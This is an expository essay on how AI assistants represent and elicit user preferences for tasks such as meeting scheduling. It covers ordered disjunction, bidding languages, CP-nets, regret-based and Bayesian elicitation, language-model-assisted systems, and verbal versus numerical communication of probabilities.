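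Most people's preferences are probably not dichotomous, even when their answers look that way. With her earlier utilities, the user will name Wednesday and Thursday whenever the minimum utility she will accept is above Tuesday's 50 and no higher than Thursday's 90. For an urgent meeting, she might lower that minimum to 45 and add Tuesday. An assistant shouldn't infer from the longer list that she has come to like Tuesdays, because only her minimum has changed.

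Treating 1 and 0 as her real utilities can also lead to bad decisions. If the assistant again had to choose between booking Tuesday and holding out for a 40 percent chance of Wednesday, it would hold out, because Tuesday now has a utility of 0. Measured by her own utilities, holding out has a regret of 10 points.

### Second choices

The user can add a fallback by saying "Wednesday or Thursday; Tuesday only if neither." This ranked day set has three levels, because the unmentioned days, Monday and Friday, come last. If ties are allowed, there are 541 ways to rank five days. Ranked day sets can express all of them, while a plain day set can express only 31.

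Logicians have a connective for fallbacks called ordered disjunction, which Lang credits to Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre. *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* explains A × B as "if possible A, but if A is not possible then at least B". The user's statement becomes

(Wednesday or Thursday) × Tuesday

Each day then gets a degree, with 1 as the best, under the rule in *Choice Logics and Their Computational Properties* (2021). A day that satisfies the left-hand side keeps its degree from that side. A day that satisfies only the right-hand side gets its degree from the right plus the number of levels on the left. Wednesday and Thursday therefore get 1, and Tuesday gets 1 + 1 = 2.

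If she had also ranked the first two days, as in (Wednesday × Thursday) × Tuesday, the left-hand side would have two levels and Tuesday would get degree 3, even though she wouldn't like Tuesday any less. The degrees are ordinal, so an agent that used them as cardinal utilities would be inventing differences.

The same problem arises when an agent combines two ranked statements. Suppose the user adds "mornings, or afternoons if there is no morning". Tuesday morning has degree 2 for the day and 1 for the time, and Wednesday afternoon has 1 and 2. Lang sorts such lists before comparing them, so the two meetings tie. The method treats one step down in the day as just as bad as one step down in the time, although the user never compared them.

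### One of these, or any number

"Wednesday or Thursday" is also ambiguous if the assistant could book both days. A user scheduling a single meeting wants one of them, but if the assistant asked when she could interview job candidates, she may be offering both.

Auction designers had to separate these meanings because bidders in a combinatorial auction bid on packages of items. *Bidding Languages* (Endriss, 2009) defines OR bids as letting the auctioneer accept any combination of a bidder's bids that share no items, and XOR bids as letting the auctioneer accept at most one. A buyer in an example from *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) needs XOR bids because they would pay $10 for a blue shirt or for a red shirt, but no more than $10 for both.

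For a set of items *S*, they define the value of two combined bids *v*₁ and *v*₂ as

XOR: max(*v*₁(*S*), *v*₂(*S*))

OR: the largest *v*₁(*R*) + *v*₂(*S* − *R*) over all ways of splitting *S* into *R* and the rest

If Wednesday is worth 100 to the user and Thursday 90, booking both is worth 100 under XOR and 190 under OR. Even 100 is too high, because a duplicate meeting wastes everybody's time. This violates Lehmann and colleagues' assumption that an extra item never lowers a package's value.

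XOR means the user wants at most one of the two days. It doesn't imply that she likes them equally, since the two bids can have different prices.

In an electricity auction, a factory that can shift its production may need power in one period or another, but not both. *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* (2025) points out that OR bids can't express this, yet the power exchange EpexSpot allows up to 100 OR package bids and only 24 XOR ones. *A General Framework for the Logical Representation of Combinatorial Exchange Protocols* (2021) adopts a more flexible bidding language, in which a bidder asks for at least *x* and at most *y* of the listed items. XOR is the case where both numbers are 1. An assistant could store the same two numbers with every set of days, using 1 and 1 for a meeting and perhaps 1 and 2 for the interviews.

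### Other things equal

Users also state preferences about features of a meeting, such as "mornings rather than afternoons". *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) quotes the philosopher Hansson on what people mean by such statements. When he told his wife that a round table was better than a square one, he was comparing tables that were otherwise similar in height, wood, price and so on, not claiming that any round table would be better than any square one.

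On this reading, "mornings rather than afternoons, other things equal" means that for every day *d*,

(*d*, morning) is better than (*d*, afternoon)

With five days, the user has made five comparisons in one sentence, each between the morning and afternoon of the same day. If she meant that she prefers any morning to any afternoon, she would have made 25, including Friday morning over Wednesday afternoon. Few users are likely to intend such a strong statement.

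Other statements have a condition. "If I travel on Tuesday, then Thursday" means that in weeks when she travels on Tuesday, she prefers a Thursday meeting to one at the same time on any other day. It implies nothing about other weeks. Lang gives the example of someone who takes sugar in coffee but not in tea.

Lang notes that adding more other-things-equal statements never removes a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones, which isn't true of most logical languages for preferences. So if the user first asks for mornings on every day and later adds "but afternoons on Thursdays", the second statement contradicts the first rather than overriding it, because the first already put Thursday morning above Thursday afternoon. To allow the exception, the assistant has to replace the general statement with a conditional one.

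### A network for day and time

A CP-net (conditional preference network) stores such statements. For each feature of a meeting, the assistant asks which other features affect the user's preference about it. These are the feature's parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the feature. For every combination of the parents' values, the user then ranks the feature's values, with everything else held equal.

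Suppose she prefers Wednesday to Thursday at any time of day, and mornings to afternoons on either day. The network then has two features, day and time, with no arrows between them. Wednesday morning is the best of the four slots and Thursday afternoon is the worst, but the network doesn't determine the order of Wednesday afternoon and Thursday morning, because that depends on which of the two preferences is stronger. She may still have a clear preference between those two slots that the assistant hasn't asked about, so they aren't necessarily incomparable for her.

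Now suppose that she prefers afternoons on Thursdays, because she trains in the morning. Time then depends on day, and the network has an arrow from day to time. The four slots fall into a complete order:

Wednesday morning > Wednesday afternoon > Thursday afternoon > Thursday morning

The first and last steps come from her preferences about time, and the middle step comes from her preference for Wednesday when the time is fixed at afternoon. So her less preferred time on Wednesday beats her preferred time on Thursday. Boutilier and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that a parent's preference takes priority even though nobody stated a priority.

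This order may be more than she meant. When she said she preferred Wednesday, she may have been thinking of Wednesday morning. If she would rather meet on Thursday afternoon than on Wednesday afternoon, her preference for Wednesday does not always hold when other things are equal. The assistant can check by asking, "Would you still want Wednesday if only the afternoon were free?"

Day sets can cause a contradiction. Suppose the assistant records "Wednesday or Thursday" as indifference between the days, other things equal, and she prefers mornings on Wednesday and afternoons on Thursday. Then Wednesday morning is better than Wednesday afternoon, which is as good as Thursday afternoon. Thursday afternoon is better than Thursday morning, which is as good as Wednesday morning, so Wednesday morning would have to be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging the two features in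 such cases, which here means asking her to rank the four slots directly.

Finding the best meeting is easy if the arrows form no loops. The assistant starts with the features that have no parents, gives each its best value, and works down the arrows. If a feature is already fixed, the assistant leaves it alone and optimises the rest. In a week when she travels on Tuesday, for example, it sets "travel" to yes, picks Thursday, and then picks the afternoon. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features. Deciding whether one given meeting beats another is much harder in general. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), it is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method stays fast as networks grow, though a meeting has too few features for this to matter.

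### Returning a shortlist

A CP-net saves the user many comparisons, but it leaves many pairs of options unordered. For example, five days, eight hours and three places combine into 120 possible meetings. If the user's preferences about each don't depend on the other two, she can rank the days, hours and places separately. This takes at most 41 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of meetings would take 7,140. The three rankings order 3,120 of those pairs and leave the other 4,020 unordered.

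In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, Alice wants a software agent to find her a smartphone on eBay. She can rank operating systems, colours and brands, and she prefers cheaper phones, but she can't rank these features by importance. She would take a Brand 3 phone with her favourite operating system over a Brand 2 phone with her second favourite, which suggests that the system matters more. But she would also take a Brand 1 phone with her second-favourite system over a Brand 2 phone with her favourite. The agent asks her to rank all the offers, and she realises that this is about as much work as comparing all the phones herself.

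Bonatti and his colleagues conclude that the agent should accept a partial order and return a short list for the user to choose from. This also lets her use knowledge she never thought to give the agent.

Alice may well have a utility function over the phones. Both of her choices follow if her favourite system is worth 5 points more than the next and the three brands are worth 10, 4 and 2, so her answers don't show that the phones are incomparable for her. The shortlist is useful because passing her utility function on to the agent would take too long.

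The meeting assistant can build its list by dropping every available meeting that another available meeting beats. If only the best of the 120 meetings is unavailable, the list has three meetings, each one step worse than the best on a single feature. The list can never contain more than 15 meetings, because there are only 15 combinations of day and place, and when two meetings share both, they differ only in the hour, so one beats the other.

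### When no common scale exists

Some gaps may remain no matter how many questions the assistant asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends calling values incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. Incomparable options lack such a scale, but some options that lack one can still be compared. The ancient Greeks had no common unit for the side and the diagonal of a square, yet they could see that the diagonal was longer.

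Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that utility functions misrepresent people whose values are incommensurable. Their example is someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. If she finds the two incomparable, no utility function can represent her preferences, because they aren't complete. They conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

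Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest two alternatives, CP-nets and utilities expressed as ranges. Suppose that Wednesday's utility runs from 80 to 100 and Thursday's from 85 to 95, and that one day is better than another only if its whole range is higher. Neither day is better, because the ranges overlap. If a nicer room raises Wednesday's range to 81 to 101, Wednesday still isn't better, as in the small-improvement argument. Single-number utilities can't produce this pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that a replacement would have to be compact too.

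A defender of utility functions can answer that the agent must still book the meeting for some day, and that by booking a day it in effect ranks that day first.

But the assistant can choose a day without a complete ranking. Amartya Sen distinguishes optimization, which requires an option at least as good as every other, from maximization, which requires only that no other option is better. If Wednesday and Thursday are incomparable and both beat the rest, neither is optimal but both are maximal, and the assistant may book either. Chang would object that only a comparison can justify a choice, but this seems too strict when the user has already said that either day will do.

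A rule that accepts any option that is not worse can lead to a worse option after several swaps. Li and colleagues define a rational negotiator as one who will swap an agreement for any other that is at least as good or incomparable. Suppose the assistant has booked the nicer room on Wednesday. A Thursday slot opens that is incomparable with this booking, so the assistant may switch. Then a slot opens in the ordinary room on Wednesday, which is incomparable with Thursday, so the assistant may switch again. The user now has the ordinary room on Wednesday, although she started with the nicer one and never changed her mind.

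The assistant can avoid this by moving a confirmed meeting only for a strictly better slot. It should also record its own choices separately from her preferences. If it books Thursday because a coin came up heads and then records that she prefers Thursday, it will treat the coin toss as her preference the next time she asks for a meeting.

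## How the agent turns statements into internal numbers

When a user says that she prefers Wednesday to Monday, she rules out every utility function that gives Monday the higher number and leaves infinitely many others. An agent can work with the functions that remain without asking her for a number. It repeats four steps:

1. It translates each statement into an inequality that her unknown utility function must satisfy.
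2. It keeps every function that satisfies the inequalities, or assigns each function a probability.
3. It recommends the option that does best across those functions.
4. If that recommendation could still be a bad one, it asks the question whose answer would improve it most.

### From a sentence to inequalities

Most statements don't compare two complete meetings; "Wednesday rather than Monday", for example, leaves out the time and the place. Domshlak and Joachims (2005), in *Unstructuring User Preferences*, translate such general statements by giving a separate weight to every feature value and every combination of values. Suppose a meeting has three features with two values each: Wednesday or another day, morning or afternoon, and in person or online. This gives 26 weights: 6 for single values, 12 for pairs and 8 for triples. A meeting's utility is the sum of the seven weights that apply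 to it.

In one of their examples, a car buyer cares more that a car is powerful or fast than that it has never had an accident. "Powerful or fast" can be true in three ways, so the statement becomes three inequalities. Similarly, a user might care more that a meeting is on Wednesday or in the morning than that it is in person:

*w*(Wednesday) + *w*(morning) + *w*(Wednesday morning) > *w*(in person)

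*w*(Wednesday) + *w*(afternoon) + *w*(Wednesday afternoon) > *w*(in person)

*w*(other day) + *w*(morning) + *w*(other-day morning) > *w*(in person)

A set of days is simpler, because no day is both Wednesday and Thursday. "Wednesday or Thursday rather than Friday" becomes *w*(Wednesday) > *w*(Friday) and *w*(Thursday) > *w*(Friday). Neither inequality compares Wednesday with Thursday, so the agent hasn't yet recorded them as equally good. "Mornings are good" becomes *w*(morning) > 0.

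Many sets of weights satisfy these inequalities. Domshlak and Joachims require each inequality to hold by a margin of at least 1 and choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares. For the day set, this gives Wednesday and Thursday 1/3 each, Friday −2/3, and Monday and Tuesday 0. Wednesday and Thursday are tied after all. The user never mentioned Monday, but the agent now ranks it below Wednesday and above Friday. This is a reasonable default for someone who hasn't said whether they like Mondays, but it comes from the agent.

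This form can represent any ordering of the options, so the agent doesn't have to assume that the user's preference about time is the same every day. The number of weights grows exponentially with the number of features, but the agent can compute the utilities without listing the weights by using the kernel method, a standard machine learning technique. With 64 general statements, the main calculation took less than a tenth of a second.

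Domshlak and Joachims tested the method on film ratings from the 45 most active users of a recommendation site. A program turned each user's ratings into statements, such as a preference for thrillers from the 1980s over non-classic horror films. The utility functions built from these statements put about 27 percent of film pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Applying the statements directly to pairs gave an error rate of about 24 percent, so converting them into utility functions lost little accuracy. General statements also worked better than comparisons of individual films. Because a program wrote the statements, the test does not show whether users can describe their own tastes this well.

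### Day, time and place

In a smaller model, the user prefers Wednesday to Monday, mornings to afternoons and meeting in person to meeting online. The agent gives day, time and place the weights *d*, *t* and *p*. A slot's utility is the sum of the weights of the features that match her preferences. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so her ideal slot has a utility of 1 and a slot that matches none of her preferences has a utility of 0.

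She adds that the day matters at least as much as the time, and at least as much as the place. This gives *d* ≥ *t* and *d* ≥ *p*. Since *d* is the largest of three weights that sum to 1, or tied for largest, it must be at least 1/3. Two slots are open:

| Slot | Preferred values | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: Wednesday afternoon, online | Day | *d* |
| B: Monday morning, in person | Time and place | *t* + *p* = 1 − *d* |

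Her statements settle some comparisons. If Wednesday morning online were open, its utility would be *d* + *t*, which is at least as high as B's *t* + *p* because *d* ≥ *p*. But her statements don't settle whether A or B is better, because B is better if *d* is below 1/2 and A is better if *d* is above 1/2.

One way to choose is minimax regret, which picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If the agent books A when B was better, the regret is (1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*, which is at most 1/3, when *d* is 1/3. If it books B when A was better, the regret is 2*d* − 1, which reaches 1 when only the day matters. The greatest possible regret is smaller for A, so the agent books A.

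The agent can also average over the permitted weights. If it treats them all as equally likely, the average of *d* is 11/18. A then has an expected utility of 0.611 and B has 0.389, so the agent again books A.

Before booking, the agent could ask the user, "A or B?" If she says A, *d* is at least 1/2, and if she says B, *d* is at most 1/2. Either way, booking the option she chose carries no regret, even though the agent still doesn't know her weights.

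The two methods give the question different values. Under minimax regret, asking reduces the worst-case regret from 1/3 to 0. But A is better under 75 percent of the permitted weights, and B is never far ahead under the rest, so the average regret of booking A without asking is only 1/36, or about 0.03. On a scale from 0 to 100, the question is worth 33 points under minimax regret and 3 under average regret. If interrupting the user counts as a loss of 5 points, only the minimax agent should ask.

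### Weights from a ranking

The user might rank all three features, with day first, time second and place third. The permitted weights then form a triangle whose corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its centre is the average of the corners:

day = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611

time = (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.278

place = (1/3) / 3 = 0.111

Decision analysts call these rank-order centroid weights. Ward Edwards and Hutton Barron proposed using them in 1994, so that people would only have to rank the features. With *n* features, the one in position *k* gets the weight

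(1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

The formula produces cardinal utilities that a ranking alone can't justify. It makes the day 2.2 times as important as the time, although the user said only that the day was at least as important. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 also fit her ranking, and under those weights she would prefer B. The centroid is a sensible starting guess, but the agent should be ready to replace it.

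### Mistaken and contradictory answers

In its usual form, minimax regret treats every answer as correct, which is a serious weakness with real users. If the user picks B by mistake, the agent discards every weighting with *d* above 1/2. If she later picks A, only *d* = 1/2 is left. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, say that minimax methods can guarantee how good a recommendation is, but consider them unsuitable for people, who give imprecise and contradictory answers.

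A Bayesian agent keeps a weighting that fits an answer badly but lowers its probability. After each answer, the agent multiplies the probability of every weighting by the chance that a user with those weights would give that answer, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent considers only three weightings, equally likely at first, and uses the Bradley-Terry model of noisy choice with a scale factor of 0.2.

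| Day weight *d* | Chance of answering "B" | Before asking | After "B" | After "B", then "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 33% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 33% | 70% | 45% |
| Expected utility of A | | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

After the user answers "B", the agent switches from A to B, which now has an expected utility of 0.53. When the user contradicts herself, the agent switches back to A, but with less confidence than it had at the start.

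The agent can also handle the contradiction by allowing a fixed margin of error. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, take a choice to mean only that the chosen option isn't worse than the other by more than a set amount. With a margin of 0.1, "B" implies that *d* is at most 0.55 and "A" implies that it is at least 0.45, so the agent can accept both. Domshlak and Joachims, like Campigotto and colleagues, instead let the agent violate an inequality for a penalty, so it looks for the weights that fit the statements best overall.

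All these methods treat a contradiction as an error. But the user may have changed her mind, or she may have picked B in a week when she was already coming to the office on Monday. Averaging the two answers would then misrepresent her in both kinds of week. If the answers differ by more than noise would explain, the agent should ask her what changed.

### Which question to ask

A common rule is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the one expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a guaranteed outcome has 0.

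A question can leave the agent very uncertain about the answer and still be useless. If the assistant offers two nearly identical rooms, it can't predict which one the user will pick, but neither can she. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

information gain = agent's uncertainty about the answer − user's own uncertainty about the answer

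The user's uncertainty here is the entropy her answer would still have if the agent knew her weights, averaged over the weights she might have. For the two rooms, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For "A or B?" with the three weightings in the table, the agent's uncertainty is 0.93 bits and the user's is 0.65, so the gain is 0.28 bits. The rule therefore favours questions that are hard for the agent to predict but easy for the user to answer, without a separate penalty for difficult ones.

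However, information about a user's weights isn't always useful for the decision. Suppose she never makes mistakes and all permitted weights are equally likely. Her answer to "Monday morning online or Monday afternoon in person?" shows whether time or place matters more to her. Both answers are equally likely, so the question provides one bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits from "A or B?". But it doesn't help the agent choose between A and B, because *d* still ranges from 1/3 to 1 and averages 0.611 whichever answer she gives.

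Some methods avoid this by measuring how much a question contributes to the result the agent needs. *LILO* (2025) describes a rule that selects the comparison expected to most increase the utility of the best option. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, picks questions by how much they reveal about the answers it has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction of the information the best question offered at the start, so users whose first answers are informative get a shorter survey.

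Calculating exactly how much each possible question would improve the decision can take too long. Campigotto and colleagues describe an earlier Bayesian method that considered every pair of options and was already impractical with 20 of them. As a shortcut, its designers suggested comparing the current favourite with the option that would be the biggest loss if wrongly passed over.

### A scheduling test with simulated users

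Campigotto and colleagues tested their program, CLEO, on scheduling. Each simulated user wanted to arrange five jobs and had three, six or nine weighted conditions. Each condition combined up to three requirements, such as two particular jobs not overlapping. CLEO wasn't given the requirements that mattered to the user, or how much they mattered.

CLEO starts by having the user rank three random schedules. It then finds weights that fit her answers. Because people usually care about only a few things, it applies a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It uses these weights to compute the best schedule and another good one that differs in at least one condition, then asks her to choose between them. It adds her answer to the others and repeats from the fitting step.

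In the two simpler settings, CLEO found the user's favourite schedule with fewer than 35 comparisons. With nine conditions, it needed 64 on average, although after 40 its recommendation was typically within 5.5 percent of the best possible utility. Few people would answer 35 questions to schedule one meeting, so the method makes sense only if the assistant can reuse what it learns for later meetings.

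The simulated users were also unusually reliable. The conditions had weights of up to 100, but the random error in each evaluation had a standard deviation of only about 3 points (a variance of 10). Such a user would misorder two schedules 10 points apart only about 1 percent of the time. Real people would probably make more mistakes, and CLEO would then need to ask more questions.

### Language models that word the questions

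These methods need a list of features before they can start, and their questions can be hard to read. Language models can help with both problems. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, an early system that combines a language model with a Bayesian model. For news recommendations, GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science. The Bayesian model kept a large sample of possible weights for these features and picked the most informative comparison. GPT-4 turned that comparison into an ordinary question with example articles, and the Bayesian model updated its weights after each answer.

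The system needed both the Bayesian model and GPT-4, as a test with about 40 people per version showed. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did. It also learned more from the comparisons it selected than from those GPT-4 selected. But when people had to interpret the feature lists without GPT-4's wording, the system's predictions were much worse, and one person wrote, "I was thoroughly confused".

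Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the features by importance, then used linear and exponential formulas to turn the rankings into weights. Those weights predicted choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned from comparisons. The study did not test rank-order centroid weights, but its result is still a reason to be careful with any fixed formula.

OPEN's Bayesian model could use only choices between two options, so it couldn't learn from replies to open-ended questions, even though those questions worked far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions. Some later systems can turn free text into numbers. *LILO* has a language model convert a user's remarks into pairwise comparisons, and then fits a utility function to them. A remark such as "I don't want to cross town before lunch" could settle many comparisons between slots at once. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes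 a user's taste in films in a paragraph of text instead of utility weights, but still selects questions by expected information. With 200 simulated users, it recommended films that got higher ratings than those from a language model that chose its questions freely, though the ratings came from another language model.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN with a division of labour similar to the one proposed for the meeting assistant. The system keeps numerical weights for matters of degree and symbolic rules for the rest. A hard rule such as "never on Friday" removes options, while a soft one such as "preferably not on Friday" counts against them. The user can compare options, compare features, confirm a rule or write freely, and the system treats each reply as evidence about the same set of weights. If an option that breaks one of the user's rules ranks near the top,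 the system can ask her about the rule.

They tested GUIDE by having it recommend one of 75 investment portfolios to five kinds of simulated investor, with 50 runs for each.

| System | Average regret after 1 question | After 5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 |
| GUIDE with pairwise comparisons only | 0.279 | |
| OPEN | 0.678 | over 10 times GUIDE's |
| PEBOL, another earlier system | 0.651 | over 10 times GUIDE's |

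The comparison is hard to interpret because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The investors' hidden utilities were also weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes. Compared with language models working alone, GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for two of the five investors and was only competitive for the other three. For some investors, the version limited to comparison questions ended with lower regret than the full system, because the full system kept asking new kinds of questions after its weights were good.

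The best recent evidence from real people comes from Zilberstein and colleagues, who wanted a policy for allocating donor hearts. They asked participants to compare the overall results of policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, rather than to choose which of two patients should get a heart. Participants answered about 40 questions on average. Each answer ruled out some of the possible weights, until the system had a good approximation of the participant's own.

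Participants could also explain their choices in writing. Language models that read the answers and explanations predicted choices no better than the simple weighted sum. This agrees with the result from OPEN, even though the models here were two years newer. The researchers then combined the participants' weights and used them to design a new policy. Measured by those weights, the current American policy achieves 66 percent of what would have been possible with perfect hindsight, and the new one achieves 95 percent.

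A weighted sum is a strong assumption, since it ignores interactions such as a preference for mornings only on Wednesdays. But some restriction like this is hard to avoid. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that more of each objective is never worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for just two people can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

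### Numbers the user never gave

The agent's averages depend on a prior, which is the probability it gives each set of weights before the user has answered anything. In the example with slots A and B, the average of 0.611 came from treating all permitted combinations of the three weights as equally likely. Treating all values of the day weight from 1/3 to 1 as equally likely would have been just as natural, and would have given an average of 0.667.

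Both priors favour A over B, but they can disagree about other decisions. Suppose the agent can either book A now or wait for a 64 percent chance of the user's ideal slot, with the worst slot otherwise. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.64. The agent should wait under the prior that gives A an average utility of 0.611, and book A under the one that gives it 0.667. The user's statements don't support one prior over the other, so the choice of prior determines whether the agent waits, even though she was never asked about that gamble.

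Recent systems use richer priors, which users don't usually see. OPEN sets its prior from GPT-4's ranking of the features. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from other people which preferences tend to go together, so one answer changes its estimates for many questions it hasn't asked. GUIDE bases its prior on a national survey of investors, so it might, for example, start with a higher estimate of risk tolerance for people who own cryptocurrency.

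Such priors can save the user time. Versions of GUIDE that lacked either the survey information or the phase that looks for features relevant to the user had an average regret above 0.44 after one question, compared with 0.28 for the versions with both. But an unusual user has to use her first few answers to correct what the agent assumed about people like her, and if the agent asks too few questions, she may get a recommendation suited to someone else.

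In GUIDE, a developer can read each survey-based rule as an English sentence and accept, edit or drop it before the system uses it. A meeting assistant could show its user the same kind of sentence, such as "I'm assuming the day matters about twice as much to you as the time." She could object to the number even if she couldn't have supplied it herself.

The agent should also keep her statements separate from the numbers it derives from them, so that it can recalculate the numbers if it changes its prior. Before acting, it can check whether any weights that fit her statements would change the decision. If none would, the false precision is harmless. If some would and the possible regret is large, it should ask her instead of relying on the average.

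### Agents that use only rankings

An agent could avoid inventing numbers by not using utilities. If it only has to book the best free day, a ranking is enough. When the outcome is uncertain, it needs a decision rule that uses only the ranking.

One such rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Another picks the option more likely to turn out better. Suppose the assistant can book Thursday now, or hold out for Wednesday and risk getting Friday. The user's utilities are again 100 for Wednesday, 90 for Thursday and 0 for Friday.

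| Chance of Wednesday | Maximin | More likely to be better | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Book Thursday | Book Thursday | Book Thursday |
| 60% | Book Thursday | Hold out | Book Thursday |
| 95% | Book Thursday | Hold out | Hold out |

Maximin ignores the odds, so it would book Thursday even if Wednesday were 99.9 percent certain. The other rule uses the odds but ignores how much better or worse each outcome is. At 60 percent, it picks a gamble worth 60 over a Thursday worth 90, even though Wednesday is only slightly better than Thursday and Friday is far worse.

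Rankings work better in some negotiations. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) studies two parties who take turns proposing an outcome. Neither may repeat an earlier proposal, and if they reject everything else, they must accept the last outcome left. If they are choosing among five days, each party can reject two proposals, so each can avoid its two worst days.

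Suppose the user ranks the days, from best to worst, Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday, Monday, Friday, and a colleague ranks them Monday, Tuesday, Friday, Thursday, Wednesday. The user's assistant can rule out Monday and Friday, and the colleague's can rule out Thursday and Wednesday, which leaves Tuesday. If both assistants know both rankings and play optimally, they will agree on Tuesday whoever starts. In general, no other outcome is better for both parties than the one the agents reach, and an agent can work out its next move in time proportional to the number of outcomes.

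Assistants usually don't know the other side's ranking. Erlich and colleagues show that, in this case, no pair of strategies is best for every possible pair of rankings. But a cautious strategy guarantees the user one of her top three days. Her assistant proposes and accepts only days from the better part of her ranking, and updates which days count as the better part after each rejection. At the start, it needs only the set of days "Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday".

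The assistants give up the chance to trade on strength of preference. They still end up on Tuesday even if the colleague barely minds which day it is and the user would lose a lot by moving from Wednesday. With some measure of strength, the colleague's assistant could concede Wednesday in return for something that matters more to the colleague.

The protocol also rules out ties and lotteries. If a user likes Wednesday and Thursday equally, she would have to let her assistant rank one first, and two deadlocked assistants couldn't agree to toss a coin. Erlich and colleagues also assume that both parties prefer any agreement to none. If the user would rather cancel the meeting than hold it on Friday, her assistant has to have Friday removed from the list before the negotiation starts.

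## Words or numbers: what people understand and what the agent should say

Once an agent has worked out numbers for the five weekdays, it has to tell its user what it plans to do and tell the other party which days to consider. Whether it should use words for this depends on what people find easy to understand and how much the words leave out.

### Symbols instead of what?

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that an AI system should communicate in symbols people already use, whatever it computes with internally. Otherwise, people would have to learn to read the system's internal representations, or the two sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and video clips. Kambhampati and colleagues think relying on raw data would put an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people. They want symbols to supplement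 other channels.

The paper describes systems from the research group that wrote it to show how such an interface might work. In one, a person training a program names the objects that matter in an image and an object detector marks them, so nobody has to outline them by hand. In another, the user asks why the system chose its plan over the one she expected, and it answers using concepts she has specified. But the paper doesn't measure cognitive load, so it supports its central claim about people only by argument.

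Sun's case for symbols also rests on argument alone. Sun adds that a useful explanation helps people understand, predict and trust what a system does.

Neither argument is a reason to prefer words to numbers, because numbers are symbols too. Kambhampati and colleagues contrast symbols with pixels. But their argument also applies to agents that learn only from comparisons. They call it "wildly cumbersome" to convey explicit preferences by comparing clips of behaviour, and a rule such as "no meetings before ten" would be just as slow to convey by comparing pairs of meetings.

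Deciding whether an agent should use words or scores requires experiments on people. The best-developed research compares phrases for probabilities, such as "likely", with figures such as "70 percent".

### Speaking in words, listening in numbers

Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, had four basketball experts forecast events in coming games. Three of the four used words for almost every forecast. Most of the students who then rated gambles on those events chose to see numbers. Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, review this experiment and two other studies with the same pattern.

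| People asked | Words for giving a probability | Numbers for receiving one |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the basketball experiment | 67% | 75% |
| Doctors (giving) and patients (receiving) | 76% | 60% |
| 442 students in a survey | 65% | 70% |

In the survey, 35 percent of people wanted to speak in words and hear numbers, and almost nobody wanted the reverse. People who preferred words found them easier and more natural, and people who preferred numbers found them more precise.

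Listeners have good reason to want numbers, because people use the same words very differently. In one experiment that Budescu and Wallsten review, 20 people came up with 111 phrases for the same 11 probabilities. One word can also cover a wide range for a single person. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel, 2022) reports that "possible" spans 63 percentage points for some doctors.

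Agreeing on definitions doesn't solve this. American weather forecasters are allowed to use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities from 30 to 50 percent. But when researchers asked forecasters about medical cases, the forecasters took "a chance" to mean 39 percent on average for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18 percent for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. People disagree about which of two phrases expresses the higher probability, as well as about the figure each phrase stands for. Dhami and Mandel report that how well people think they have communicated is unrelated to how well they have, so people probably don't notice when they are misunderstood.

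Even so, the format affects people's decisions surprisingly little. In one experiment, participants bet on spinners described either in numbers or in their own words. With numbers, they won 1.2 percent more and lost 4.7 percent less. In another, one person saw the spinner and described it to a second person, who bid for the gamble. Average bids and expected gains were the same for words and numbers, although bids based on words had about 2.4 times the variance. Budescu and Wallsten suggest that a listener who has to act chooses a value near the middle of what a phrase could mean, so misreadings largely cancel out over many decisions.

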